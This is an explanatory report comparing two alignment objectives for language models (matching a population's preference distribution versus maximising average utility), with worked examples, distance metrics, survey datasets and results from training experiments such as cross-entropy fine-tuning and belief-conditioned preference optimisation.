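# Matching a population's preferences or maximising its average utility in language model alignment

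## Two objectives and one example

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further so that its replies suit the people who use it. Researchers call this second stage alignment, and much of it relies on people judging which of two replies is better.

People's judgments differ, though. Residents of a city disagree about whether it should close more streets to cars, and teachers disagree about how blunt feedback on an essay should be. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, add that disagreement can persist among people of similar demographic backgrounds, so sorting users by age or country does not remove it.

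A developer who knows exactly how a population's preferences are split still has to choose an objective for the model. The model could give each answer as often as the population favours it, or it could give the answers that satisfy people most on average. These objectives usually call for different models, although either could be described as "reflecting what people want".

### From comparisons to a trained model

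Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the reply a user sees is drawn at random according to those probabilities. These probabilities are the model's *policy*. For example, a model that answers A to a question 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has a policy of 0.7 and 0.3 on that question. Training changes the policy, and the two objectives define the best policy differently.

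The usual way to turn human judgements into a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's question. They then collect preference data, mostly by showing annotators a prompt with two responses and asking them to pick the better one, and use it to train a reward model, which scores responses and is meant to predict how much people will like them. In the last step, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards those that scored well. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the effect as making preferred answers more likely and unfavoured ones less likely. A penalty normally keeps the policy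 from drifting too far from the reference policy, the model before preference training.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. Lambert places it after training on example instructions and alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Disagreement among users hardly matters for those tasks, but it does matter for the part that RLHF handles, which Lambert describes as largely a question of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

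Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a score and that the chance of an annotator picking one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each response an even chance, and a gap of about 0.85 gives the higher-scoring response a 70% chance. The reward model has a single set of scores, however many people supplied the comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices at once.

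This loses information, because data of this kind cannot distinguish a divided public from a uniformly lukewarm one. Suppose that 70% of annotators firmly prefer A to B, that 30% firmly prefer B, and that each of them compares the two once. A wins 70% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap between their scores is 0.85. Now suppose instead that every annotator leans slightly towards A and picks it 70% of the time. A again wins 70% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap is again 0.85.

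### Matching and average utility

*Matching* requires a *target distribution*, which is the share of a specified population that favours each response. A policy matches when its probabilities equal those shares. If 70% favour A and 30% favour B, the matching policy gives A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. These probabilities don't depend on how much anyone would mind getting the other response.

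*Average utility* instead measures how satisfied users are. Gölz and colleagues assign each user a utility for each response, a number between 0 and 1. The average utility of a response is its mean utility over all users. The average utility of a policy is the mean over the responses it produces, weighted by how often it produces them. Economists and philosophers call this quantity utilitarian social welfare.

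A policy's average utility is a weighted average over responses, so it can never exceed the average utility of the best single response. A policy can therefore always maximise average utility by putting all its probability on one response, and spreading probability over several responses lowers the average unless they all tie for first place. A matching policy, by contrast, spreads its probability whenever people disagree. This conflict follows from the definitions of the two objectives, regardless of how well a training method works.

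### The 70/30 example

Suppose that 70% of a model's users want answer A to some question and 30% want answer B. Each user gets utility 1 from the favourite and 0 from the other answer. The model cannot tell which kind of user is asking, so it gives everybody A with the same probability q, and B with probability 1 − q. A user who wants A then has an expected utility of q, and a user who wants B has 1 − q. Over all users the average is

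0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The average increases with q, so it is highest at q = 1. The table compares the two objectives with a coin flip. Its last two columns give the *group utilities*, the average satisfaction within each group of users.

| Policy | q | Average utility | Utility of users who want A | Utility of users who want B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
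| Matching | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Maximising average utility | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |

Matching costs 0.12 of average utility here, about a sixth of what the users could have had. Maximising costs the minority everything.

It is tempting to picture matching as a policy that serves the minority its own answer. It does not work that way, because the model draws its answer without knowing who is asking. Take 100 users who each ask once. Under matching, on average, 49 of the 70 who want A get it and 21 get B; of the 30 who want B, 9 get it and 21 get A. That makes 42 people with the wrong answer, and half of them belong to the majority. If the model always answers A, only 30 people go without, but they are the same 30 every time. Whether 42 scattered disappointments are better or worse than 30 concentrated ones is a question about fairness, and no further calculation settles it. (A model that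 did know who was asking could give all 100 their favourite and reach an average of 1.)

Maximising average utility gives the same result as majority rule in this example only because everybody cares equally. Suppose instead that the 70% care mildly, with utility 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B, and the 30% stay as they were. Answer A now has an average utility of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and answer B has 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. The maximising policy now always gives B, against the wishes of the majority. The target distribution has not changed, so the matching policy still gives A with probability 0.7, for an average utility of about 0.47. Pairwise comparisons may not reflect the change at all, because A still wins 70% of the time if annotators pick their favourite.

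### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want models to accommodate disagreement call their goal *pluralism*, and matching is one version of it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public regards as acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects whichever value, school of thought or group of people it is asked to represent. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each response with the same probability as a reference population does, which is what this report calls matching.

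Wu and Bodhwani apply all three tests to one question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, with invented shares: 50% of residents would expand broadly, 30% would expand with exemptions and 20% would keep current access. A model passes the Overton test if it covers all three positions. It passes the steerable test if, when told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it explains and follows that priority. It passes the distributional test if it takes the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that sets out all three positions in every reply would pass the Overton test, but its replies need not reflect the shares. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict in a single model.

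They also see limits to distributional pluralism. A matching model gives a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it, unless developers first restrict the range of acceptable answers. The model also needs a population to match, and nobody has said which one a general assistant should use. For many open-ended prompts, it is unclear whether there are any data on how often people give each response.

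None of the three kinds maximises average utility. Sorensen and colleagues describe RLHF as based on the assumption that a model should fit the "average" human preference, which treats variation between people as noise. They use average utility as a way to score models instead. In their "jury-pluralistic" benchmark, each member of a chosen jury has a utility for each response, and a welfare function combines these utilities into one number. They suggest a family of welfare functions with a single setting for aversion to inequality. The function is the plain average when the setting is 0, and it approaches the utility of the worst-off juror as the setting goes to infinity.

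That family connects the two objectives in the 70/30 example. Sorensen and colleagues apply it to single responses, but it works equally well on each user's expected utility, which is q or 1 − q. If s is the setting, the best policy gives A and B in the ratio (7/3)^(1/s) to 1. As s approaches 0, q approaches 1, which is the maximising policy. At s = 1, the function is the geometric mean of the users' utilities and the ratio is 7 to 3, so q = 0.7, which is exactly the matching policy. At s = 2, q is about 0.60, and as s grows further, q approaches 0.5.

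So matching is a middle position on inequality here, and someone who cares only about the worse-off group should prefer the coin flip. The result at s = 1 is fragile, though, because it depends on users getting nothing from the answer they did not want. If everybody got 0.5 from it, the same setting would favour giving A every time.

### The complaint that matching overlooks utility

In *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work on pluralism "typically only focuses on replicating the target preference distribution" and so overlooks *collaborative utility*, their term for the overall value of a model's responses as the whole user population judges them. They cite a 2015 paper on recommender systems by Zheng, Chan and Ip for this idea, and they compute the utility from feedback such as upvotes. They also criticise methods that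 pursue utility alone, which they say push a model towards a narrow set of high-reward responses. Their own method rewards both upvotes and diversity.

The complaint is logically sound. In the 70/30 example, any measure of resemblance to the population gives a perfect score to the policy with an average utility of 0.58 and a lower score to the policy with 0.70. The complaint is less reliable as a description of earlier work, since the four works Huang and colleagues cite for it do rather different things.

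Two of the four works measure opinions but don't train a model to match them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared nine language models' answer probabilities with the public's answers. They caution that exactly matching the US population's opinions may not be desirable, so they offer their dataset as a probe and warn against optimising it indiscriminately. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared one model with the public country by country, using 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of American and 83.08% of Russian respondents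 chose it. Durmus and colleagues state that they aim to measure which views a model over- or under-represents, and that they do not prescribe how models should reflect human values. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) also read both works as using their measures only as probes, and argued against them that raising such measures is in many cases desirable.

The remaining two works are methods. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, learn a reward function for each user from pairwise comparisons and judge it by how well it predicts the user's choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes PAL as learning personalised or subgroup-conditioned reward functions. The procedure does not compare a policy with a target distribution, and a reward function is, if anything, something to maximise. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, come closest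 to what Huang and colleagues describe. They train a separate module to predict what share of a group's answers each option receives, and score it by how similar the predicted shares are to the actual ones. But they also propose using the module as a drop-in reward for ordinary policy optimisation. A policy that simply maximised that reward would always give the group's most popular answer instead of reproducing its shares.

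"Matching" means several different things in this literature. It can mean measuring how closely a model's answers resemble a survey, predicting a group's shares with a separate module, or, very loosely, learning what individual users like. Only some work makes the policy itself equal to a target distribution. Huang and colleagues blur the distinction between matching and maximising when they write that maximising collaborative utility effectively matches the policy's sampling frequency to the distribution of human feedback. In the 70/30 example, with each user upvoting their favourite, the maximising policy would always give A, because A collects more upvotes. Their "Distributional Alignment" metric is an entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. It is highest when a model's responses resemble all the reference answers equally, whatever share of the upvotes each answer received.

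Studies also differ in whose shares they match. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the studies that met their criteria by objective and by reference population, counting a study more than once if it fell under several headings. Of the 18 entries under distributional pluralism, 3 used a whole population as the reference, 10 used countries or regions and 5 used subgroups. Matching shares at one level does not guarantee matching them at another. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A, but the model gives A a probability of 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The population and the model both split 50/50 overall, a perfect match, but the model's probability of A is off by 0.6 for each group.

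## Defining the target and measuring both objectives

A developer who wants a model to match a population's preferences has to decide which people to include and which of their preferences to count. A developer who wants to maximise average utility also has to decide which people to include, because the average depends on who is in it.

### Whose preferences count

Wu and Bodhwani separate a model's objective from its *human reference*, the people whose judgements define success. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. American adults count as a whole population if they aren't divided further. One survey can supply several references, since the answer shares among all respondents are a different target from those among respondents aged 65 and over.

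When groups don't overlap and together include everyone, the population's shares are a weighted average of the groups' shares:

p(y) = Σ_g w_g p_g(y)

Here p_g(y) is the share of group g that favours response y, and w_g is the group's weight. The weights can change the target a lot. On the previous section's question about democracy and the economy, Durmus and colleagues report that 41.2% of American, 48.67% of Turkish and 83.08% of Russian respondents chose the economy. The economy is therefore a minority answer for a model that serves only Americans, but the majority answer, at about 58%, if the three countries have equal weight. Weighting by population would give a share between these two, since the United States has more people than the other two countries together.

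Weighting groups by population describes what people think, while weighting them equally reflects a judgement about how much each group ought to matter. Equal weighting also depends on how the groups are defined, because splitting one group in two doubles its influence relative to the others even if nobody changes their mind. Wu and Bodhwani accept both kinds of weighting, but ask researchers to state whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it.

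Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) argue in *Prompts to Proxies* that a general assistant has no obvious reference population because its training data come from many groups that developers often don't document. They instead use social surveys, which define their populations. This lets researchers check the target, but the people a survey represents may not be the people who use the model.

### Which quantity to match

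"What people prefer" can mean several different quantities, even for a fixed set of people and a single question. Suppose residents ask an assistant whether closing a high street to cars will hurt its shops. It can reply "yes", "no" or "it depends on the street". A researcher asks 100 residents to rank these replies from best to worst:

- 45 choose the order yes, depends, no
- 35 choose no, depends, yes
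- 15 choose depends, yes, no
- 5 choose depends, no, yes

The researcher also runs a poll that offers only "yes" and "no", and 60 residents answer yes. Finally, the researcher asks how likely the shops are to be harmed. Those who answered yes put the probability at 60% on average, and those who answered no put it at 10%.

| Quantity | Among these residents | Policy that matches it |
|---|---|---|
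| Survey answers (yes/no poll) | 60% yes, 40% no | yes 0.60, no 0.40 |
| First choices among the three replies | 45% yes, 20% depends, 35% no | yes 0.45, depends 0.20, no 0.35 |
| Pairwise preference rates | 55% prefer depends to yes; 65% prefer depends to no; 60% prefer yes to no | yes 0.35, depends 0.42, no 0.23 |
| Beliefs | average probability of harm 0.40 | yes 0.40, no 0.60 |

In the pairwise row, the policy's odds between any two replies match how often residents prefer one to the other. An exact match is not always possible, and here the rate for yes against no is 60.3% instead of 60%. "It depends" is the first choice of the fewest residents, but a majority prefers it to each alternative, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A model that matches first choices gives it least often, while one that matches pairwise rates gives it most often. The belief target reverses the poll result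 because the residents who answered no are much surer of their answer.

The poll also doesn't show that 20 residents' favourite reply was not on offer. More generally, Wu and Bodhwani point out that respondents cannot select a viewpoint that is not among the candidates, so even a very diverse sample of people can produce a narrow target.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to match the share of people who rank each response first, while *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) works with pairwise rates, the share who prefer one response to another. This difference matters in practice because preference data usually consist of pairwise comparisons, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, do not determine first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each response wins half its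 comparisons against each other response, and B is nobody's favourite. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pairwise rate is still 50%, but B is the favourite of half the population and A is nobody's. A training method that uses only pairwise rates cannot distinguish these populations, so it cannot reproduce first-choice shares in every case. The rule that reproduces these shares exactly is called *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite.

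### Surveys as a source of targets

Public surveys are the most readily available source of a target distribution. Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021 with its American Trends Panel. Pew recruits panel members by writing to a random sample of postal addresses, and it reaches households without internet access by phone or by lending them tablets. Each poll drew between 2,524 and 10,221 responses. The dataset gives the share of respondents who chose each answer, for the whole sample and for 60 demographic groups, with weights that correct for over- and under-representation.

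Small decisions in processing survey responses affect the target. Santurkar and colleagues exclude refusals when calculating each answer's share and compare refusals separately. If 56% of respondents say yes, 24% say no and 20% refuse, the target becomes 70% yes and 30% no.

GlobalOpinionQA, the cross-national dataset from Durmus and colleagues, combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey requires a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country. A country's target for each option is the share of people who chose it among those who answered the question.

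Both datasets record opinion imperfectly. Santurkar and colleagues note that the American panel has had problems with social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Wu and Bodhwani add that apparent differences between countries can come from translation or how interviewers collected the answers. Opinions also change, and a model trained on OpinionQA in 2026 would match views that are five to nine years old. Finally, both datasets use multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a model's answers to them predict what it writes in conversation.

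Sampling error also makes small subgroups hard to measure. The standard error of a share p estimated from n randomly drawn respondents is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,524 respondents, the smallest OpinionQA poll estimates a share of 70% to within about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a group that makes up 2% of that sample, or about 50 people, the margin grows to about 13 points, and survey weights widen it further. Even a model that matched this group's true 70/30 split exactly would appear to miss by about 5 points on average.

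Combining attributes makes this much worse. OpinionQA has four age bands, four regions, four party categories and six levels of education. Crossing them gives 384 groups, with fewer than seven respondents each on average in the smallest poll. Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing the number of respondents behind each subgroup result. They also suggest partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards that of a larger population. Pooling reduces noise but assumes that the groups resemble each other, so Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to state that assumption.

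### Distance from the target

Let p(y) be the target share of response y, and π(y) the probability that the policy gives it. Researchers can measure π(y) by reading off the probability a model puts on each answer letter, sampling many replies and counting, or asking the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods are not interchangeable. Users see sampled replies, so a claim about what users receive should rest on samples, or on probabilities checked against samples.

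*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(π, p) = ½ Σ_y |π(y) − p(y)|

Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn the policy into the target. In the 70/30 example, the policy that always gives A has a total variation of ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, the coin flip has 0.2, and the matching policy has 0.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)), which measures how badly Q predicts responses that in fact follow P. KL is infinite whenever Q rules out a response that P allows. KL(p‖π) would therefore give the always-A policy the same infinite score whether 30% of people wanted B or 1% did. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, m = ½(π + p):

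JS(π, p) = ½ KL(π‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m)

For the always-A policy, m gives A a probability of 0.85 and B 0.15. The two KL terms are 0.163 and 0.072, and their mean, the divergence, is about 0.117 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum is ln 2, about 0.693 nats. With base-2 logarithms, the same divergence is 0.169 bits. Durmus and colleagues score similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. The always-A policy therefore scores 0.66 in nats and 0.59 in bits, so a score is hard to interpret if the base isn't reported.

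Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence take no account of which answers are close to each other. That is a defect when answers have an order. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest total cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other, where cost is the amount moved times the distance moved. If the N answers sit at positions 1 to N, it is

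W(π, p) = Σ_k |F_π(k) − F_p(k)|, for k from 1 to N − 1,

where F(k) is the total probability of answers 1 to k. Their alignment score is 1 − W/(N − 1), averaged over questions.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces an OpinionQA item that shows how total variation and Wasserstein distance differ. Respondents said what priority the government should give to more education spending: 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". A model that always answers "a lower priority" has nearly the same total variation from these responses as one that always answers "should not be done" (0.92 and 0.96), but their Wasserstein distances are about 1.5 and 2.4. The Wasserstein calculation assumes that neighbouring answers are equally far apart, which is debatable here because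 "should not be done" rejects the spending altogether. With only two answers, the two measures are the same.

All of these are overall measures, and a good overall score can conceal a response that the policy never gives. Kim and colleagues define a *proportionality level* that depends on the worst-served response:

α = min_y π(y)/p(y), over responses with p(y) > 0,

where p(y) is specifically the share of people who rank y first. An α of 1 means exact proportionality, and an α of 0 means that the policy never gives some people's favourite. The always-A policy has α = 0, and the coin flip has 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

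Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which respondents split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three answers and a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation is only 0.1, but α is 0. A policy of 0.63, 0.18 and 0.19 has nearly the same total variation, 0.09, but an α of 0.9. Total variation can never exceed 1 − α, so a high α guarantees a small total variation. The reverse does not hold, so someone who cares about small minorities should ask for α, or at least for a list of the answers a model leaves out.

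### Average utility and win rate

With n users, and u_i(y) for user i's utility from response y, the *average utility* of a policy is

U(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_y π(y) u_i(y).

The formula requires utilities on a common scale, so that 0.6 means the same for one user as for another, but it doesn't require a target distribution. Developers rarely observe these utilities, so they substitute ratings or clicks, although Wu and Bodhwani caution that users don't necessarily endorse what they engage with.

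*Win rate* is easier to measure. It compares two policies, and it is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers a response from π to a response from a rival policy π′:

Win(π, π′) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′)

P(y ≻ y′) is the share of users who prefer y to y′, and it is ½ when the responses are identical. In the 70/30 example, the always-A policy has a win rate of 0.56 against the matching policy. Both policies give A with probability 0.7, and these ties contribute 0.7 × ½ = 0.35. The matching policy gives B with probability 0.3, and 70% of users prefer A to B, which contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An evaluator who discards ties would instead report a win rate of 0.70.

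| Policy | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (nats) | α | Win rate against matching | Average utility | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Always A (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.117 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Coin flip (0.5, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1 |

Win rate and average utility rank the three policies in the same order here, but not in the earlier variation where the 70% care only mildly. Each person's favourite is unchanged in that variation, so the always-A policy still beats the matching policy with a win rate of 0.56, but its average utility is now lower (0.42 against about 0.47). A policy can win more comparisons while leaving people less satisfied on average because win rate does not measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal this problem,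 as the section on training for average utility explains.

### Diversity is not matching

The last column of the table gives the *entropy* of each policy, H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y), which is highest when a policy gives every response equally often. Researchers often use entropy to measure diversity, but a policy can have high entropy without accurately representing disagreement in the population. In the 70/30 example, the coin flip has the greatest possible entropy but misses the target by 0.2. The matching policy has lower entropy because the population is not evenly divided.

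The error grows as people agree more. If 95% of a population favours A, the coin flip misses the target by 0.45, while the policy that always gives A misses by only 0.05. On such a question the least diverse policy is much the closer of the two. Entropy involves only the policy, and a measure of matching has to involve the target as well. (Huang and colleagues' entropy-based metric has the same limitation.)

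Entropy can be useful in building a matching system. Wang and colleagues prompt a language model to play many different respondents, and use entropy to look for respondents who answer differently from one another, so that there are varied answers to combine. They divide entropy by its maximum, log K for K answer options, to make questions with different numbers of options comparable. This stage uses no human answers. They then weight the simulated respondents so that their combined answers reproduce actual survey shares, and judge the result by its error on questions held back from the fitting.

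### Open-ended answers

All the distances above assume a fixed list of responses, which ordinary replies don't have. Two people who agree will word their answers differently, and so will a model on two attempts. Jo gives the example of "umbrella", "Umbrella" and "parasol", which a computer treats as three answers. Somebody has to group equivalent replies before a distance is meaningful, and the grouping affects the score.

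Suppose people name something that protects them from the sun. Half say "umbrella", 30% "sun hat" and 20% "sunglasses". A model says "umbrella" 20% of the time, "parasol" 30%, "sun hat" 10% and "sunglasses" 40%. If only identical wording counts as the same answer, the total variation distance between the people's answers and the model's is 0.5. Treating "parasol" as "umbrella" lowers it to 0.2. Sorting the answers into things people carry and things people wear lowers it to 0, because both the people and the model split evenly between the two categories.

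Merging clusters can never increase total variation, so a coarser clustering can make the model's match to the population look better but never worse. An evaluator should therefore fix the clusters before comparing models, at a level of detail that users would care about. For a political question, sorting replies by the side they take may be too coarse. Wu and Bodhwani observe that a model can match how often people give an answer without matching their reasons for it.

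An experiment by Jo shows how much it can matter, on real data, how the answer list is built. Jo trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each put to a panel of 100 people, and measured total variation in two ways. The first method takes only the answers people gave and adds up the model's probability for each. The trained model averaged 0.45 by this method. The second method generates 100 answers from the model, clusters them by meaning and rescales the clusters' probabilities to sum to 1. The same model averaged 0.67 by this method on questions outside its training data.

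The lower figure does not indicate a better match. As Jo acknowledges, probabilities restricted to the listed answers do not sum to 1, so a model that never produced any listed answer would score 0.5 when it should score 1. The original model scored close to 0.5 for this reason. With clustering, it shared no answer with the panel on about 30% of questions, and training reduced that to about 20% on questions not used in training.

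A developer can estimate average utility by sampling replies, asking users to rate each one and taking the mean, without having to decide which replies count as the same answer and cluster them. This makes average utility the easier objective to measure when replies are long or varied, provided that the ratings fairly measure satisfaction.

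## Training a model to match a population

A matching method needs a training objective that reaches its optimum when the policy equals the target distribution. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the loss that developers already use to train language models on text. Some researchers have applied it directly to the shares of survey respondents who gave each answer, and others have built methods that work from a few example answers, from models of separate communities or from pairwise comparisons. They evaluated these methods by distance from a target or by accuracy in predicting people's choices. None measured average utility, so their experiments do not show whether users became more or less satisfied as a model moved closer to its target.

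### Why cross-entropy leads to the target

With p(y) for the target shares and π(y) for the policy, as before, the cross-entropy loss is

L(π) = −Σ_y p(y) ln π(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖π).

H(p) is the entropy of the target, which depends only on the population, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is zero when the policy equals the target and positive otherwise. The loss therefore has one minimum, at the target. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

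In the 70/30 example, the loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that the policy gives A. The loss is 0.69 for the coin flip, 0.61 for the matching policy and 0.76 for a policy that gives A 90% of the time, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. Moving q from 0.7 to 0.9 raises average utility from 0.58 to 0.66 but makes the loss worse.

Training approaches the minimum of the cross-entropy loss in small steps. A model computes a raw score for each answer, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's logit is π(y) − p(y), the policy's probability for that answer minus its target share. If the target share for A is 0.7 and the model gives A with probability 0.9, the gap is 0.2 and training lowers A's logit. The adjustment shrinks as the model's probability of A falls, and reaches zero at 0.7.

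A developer doesn't need to know the shares in advance. If 100 people each supply one answer, training on the 100 answers separately gives the same average loss as training on their combined shares. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on people's answers is therefore a matching method, provided that the people are representative. It can fail if the model sees the same examples so often that it memorises them, because it then repeats whichever answer happened to accompany each prompt. (Training for average utility can also end at a matching policy, but only with a particular kind of regularisation.)

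### Survey answers

Jo applied this loss to OpinionQA, using a small model with one billion parameters. Jo trained the model on 70% of the roughly 1,500 questions to reproduce the share of Americans who chose each answer letter, and kept 15% for testing. Before training, the mean Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to questions the model had not seen. Jo does not say whether these distances are divided by the length of the answer scale, so they are more useful for comparison with each other than as absolute errors.

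Much of this improvement is possible without retraining. A developer can change a model's *temperature*, a number that divides every logit before the model converts them into probabilities. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly, which helps when a model is overconfident, but it never changes which answer is most likely. The single temperature that Jo found worked best across the training questions reduced the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement from training. The 0.22 and 0.17 are means over the whole dataset, while 0.13 is for test questions only, but Jo split the questions at random, so this should make little difference to the comparison.

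Jo also tried choosing the best temperature for each question separately, which gave 0.11. Jo concludes that training beats temperature scaling, but that is true only of using a single temperature for all questions. Choosing a temperature for each question is impractical because it requires the public's answers to the questions the model is supposed to predict.

Training on one topic usually helped with others. Jo trained the model on each of eight topics in turn, including religion, gender and politics, and tested it on the rest. The distance fell for all but one of the topic pairs. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions, after training on politics or the COVID-19 pandemic. A developer may therefore not need survey data on every subject, although all these questions came from the same series of American polls.

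As a side effect, the trained model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test with one correct answer per question, fell in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo plotted. Jo suspects that training on answer letters made the model less certain about letters in general.

A more serious limitation appeared when Jo asked the trained model open questions. Its replies, including those about the death penalty and universal healthcare, were not discernibly different from the original model's. Jo finds this unsurprising, since training had involved only single-letter answers. A chatbot developer could therefore match a public survey closely without changing what users read.

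### Longer answers

Cross-entropy also works for longer answers, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. In the earlier example, half of people answer "umbrella", 30% "sun hat" and 20% "sunglasses". If the model writes the last two as "sun" followed by "hat" or "glasses", the target for the first token is 50% for the start of "umbrella" and 50% for "sun". After "sun", the target is 60% for "hat" and 40% for "glasses". A model that matches the targets at every step gives each complete answer its correct probability.

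Jo trained a second copy of the model on *Family Feud* in this way, giving extra weight to the first token because an error there affects everything after it. Jo used only about 870 questions for training because computing power was limited. The trained model's clustered total variation on new questions was 0.67, only a little below the original model's score of about 0.74. Even on the training questions, it was 0.60.

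This model also lost some of its creative ability, though its MMLU scores improved. Its jokes were more varied than before, but it often left out the punchline, and it cut off about a third of its short stories. The short training answers are the likely cause of the decline, since the model had learned from them to stop after a few words. But Jo did not train a comparison model on equally short answers without a distribution to match, so the experiment can't show whether matching itself harms creative writing.

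For replies of a paragraph or more, matching the exact wording is hopeless, because two people with the same opinion will almost never write the same paragraph. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, got round this by separating the opinion from the wording. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, trains a model to produce a *belief* first, such as "somewhat good job", and then a reply that expresses it. The probability of a reply is then

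π(y) = Σ_b π(b) π(y | b),

where π(b) is the probability of belief b and π(y | b) is the probability of the reply given that belief. Only π(b) has to match the population.

Training has one part for each factor. The first part moves π(b) towards the share of people who hold each belief, using a KL divergence and a cross-entropy term. The second part uses pairs of replies to train the model to favour a reply that expresses the stated belief over one that expresses a different belief. One person may prefer a reply that praises a policy and another a reply that condemns it. Attaching a belief to each pair stops these preferences from contradicting each other in the data, because each can be right for the belief attached to it.

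Yao and colleagues took their targets from GlobalOpinionQA and trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rewrote the survey questions as conversation and wrote a reply for each answer. When they trained Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two models they used, to match American opinion, supervised fine-tuning gave a mean Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.122. Their method reduced the distance to 0.068. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model, increased it to 0.352. DPO training started from a fine-tuned model, so it worsened a match that fine-tuning had already achieved. The results for Pakistan and South Africa followed the same pattern.

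When Yao and colleagues ran the two parts of the training separately, matching the beliefs directly brought the model much closer to the target, but the second part did not. The second part affects whether the reply agrees with the stated belief, and the results for this were weaker. When they used GPT-4o as a judge, only 58% of the Pythia model's replies for the United States were rated as expressing the stated belief. The distance of 0.068 was measured on the belief labels, so it is weak evidence of the opinions users would read in the replies.

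Their example of a minority view surviving is also weak evidence. A model trained with their method was asked about the European Union's response to climate change and replied that the EU was doing a "very bad job", a view held by 8% of respondents. A matching policy would give that reply about once in 12 attempts, but a policy that matched badly might also give it sometimes. Distinguishing the two would require counting how often the view appears over many replies.

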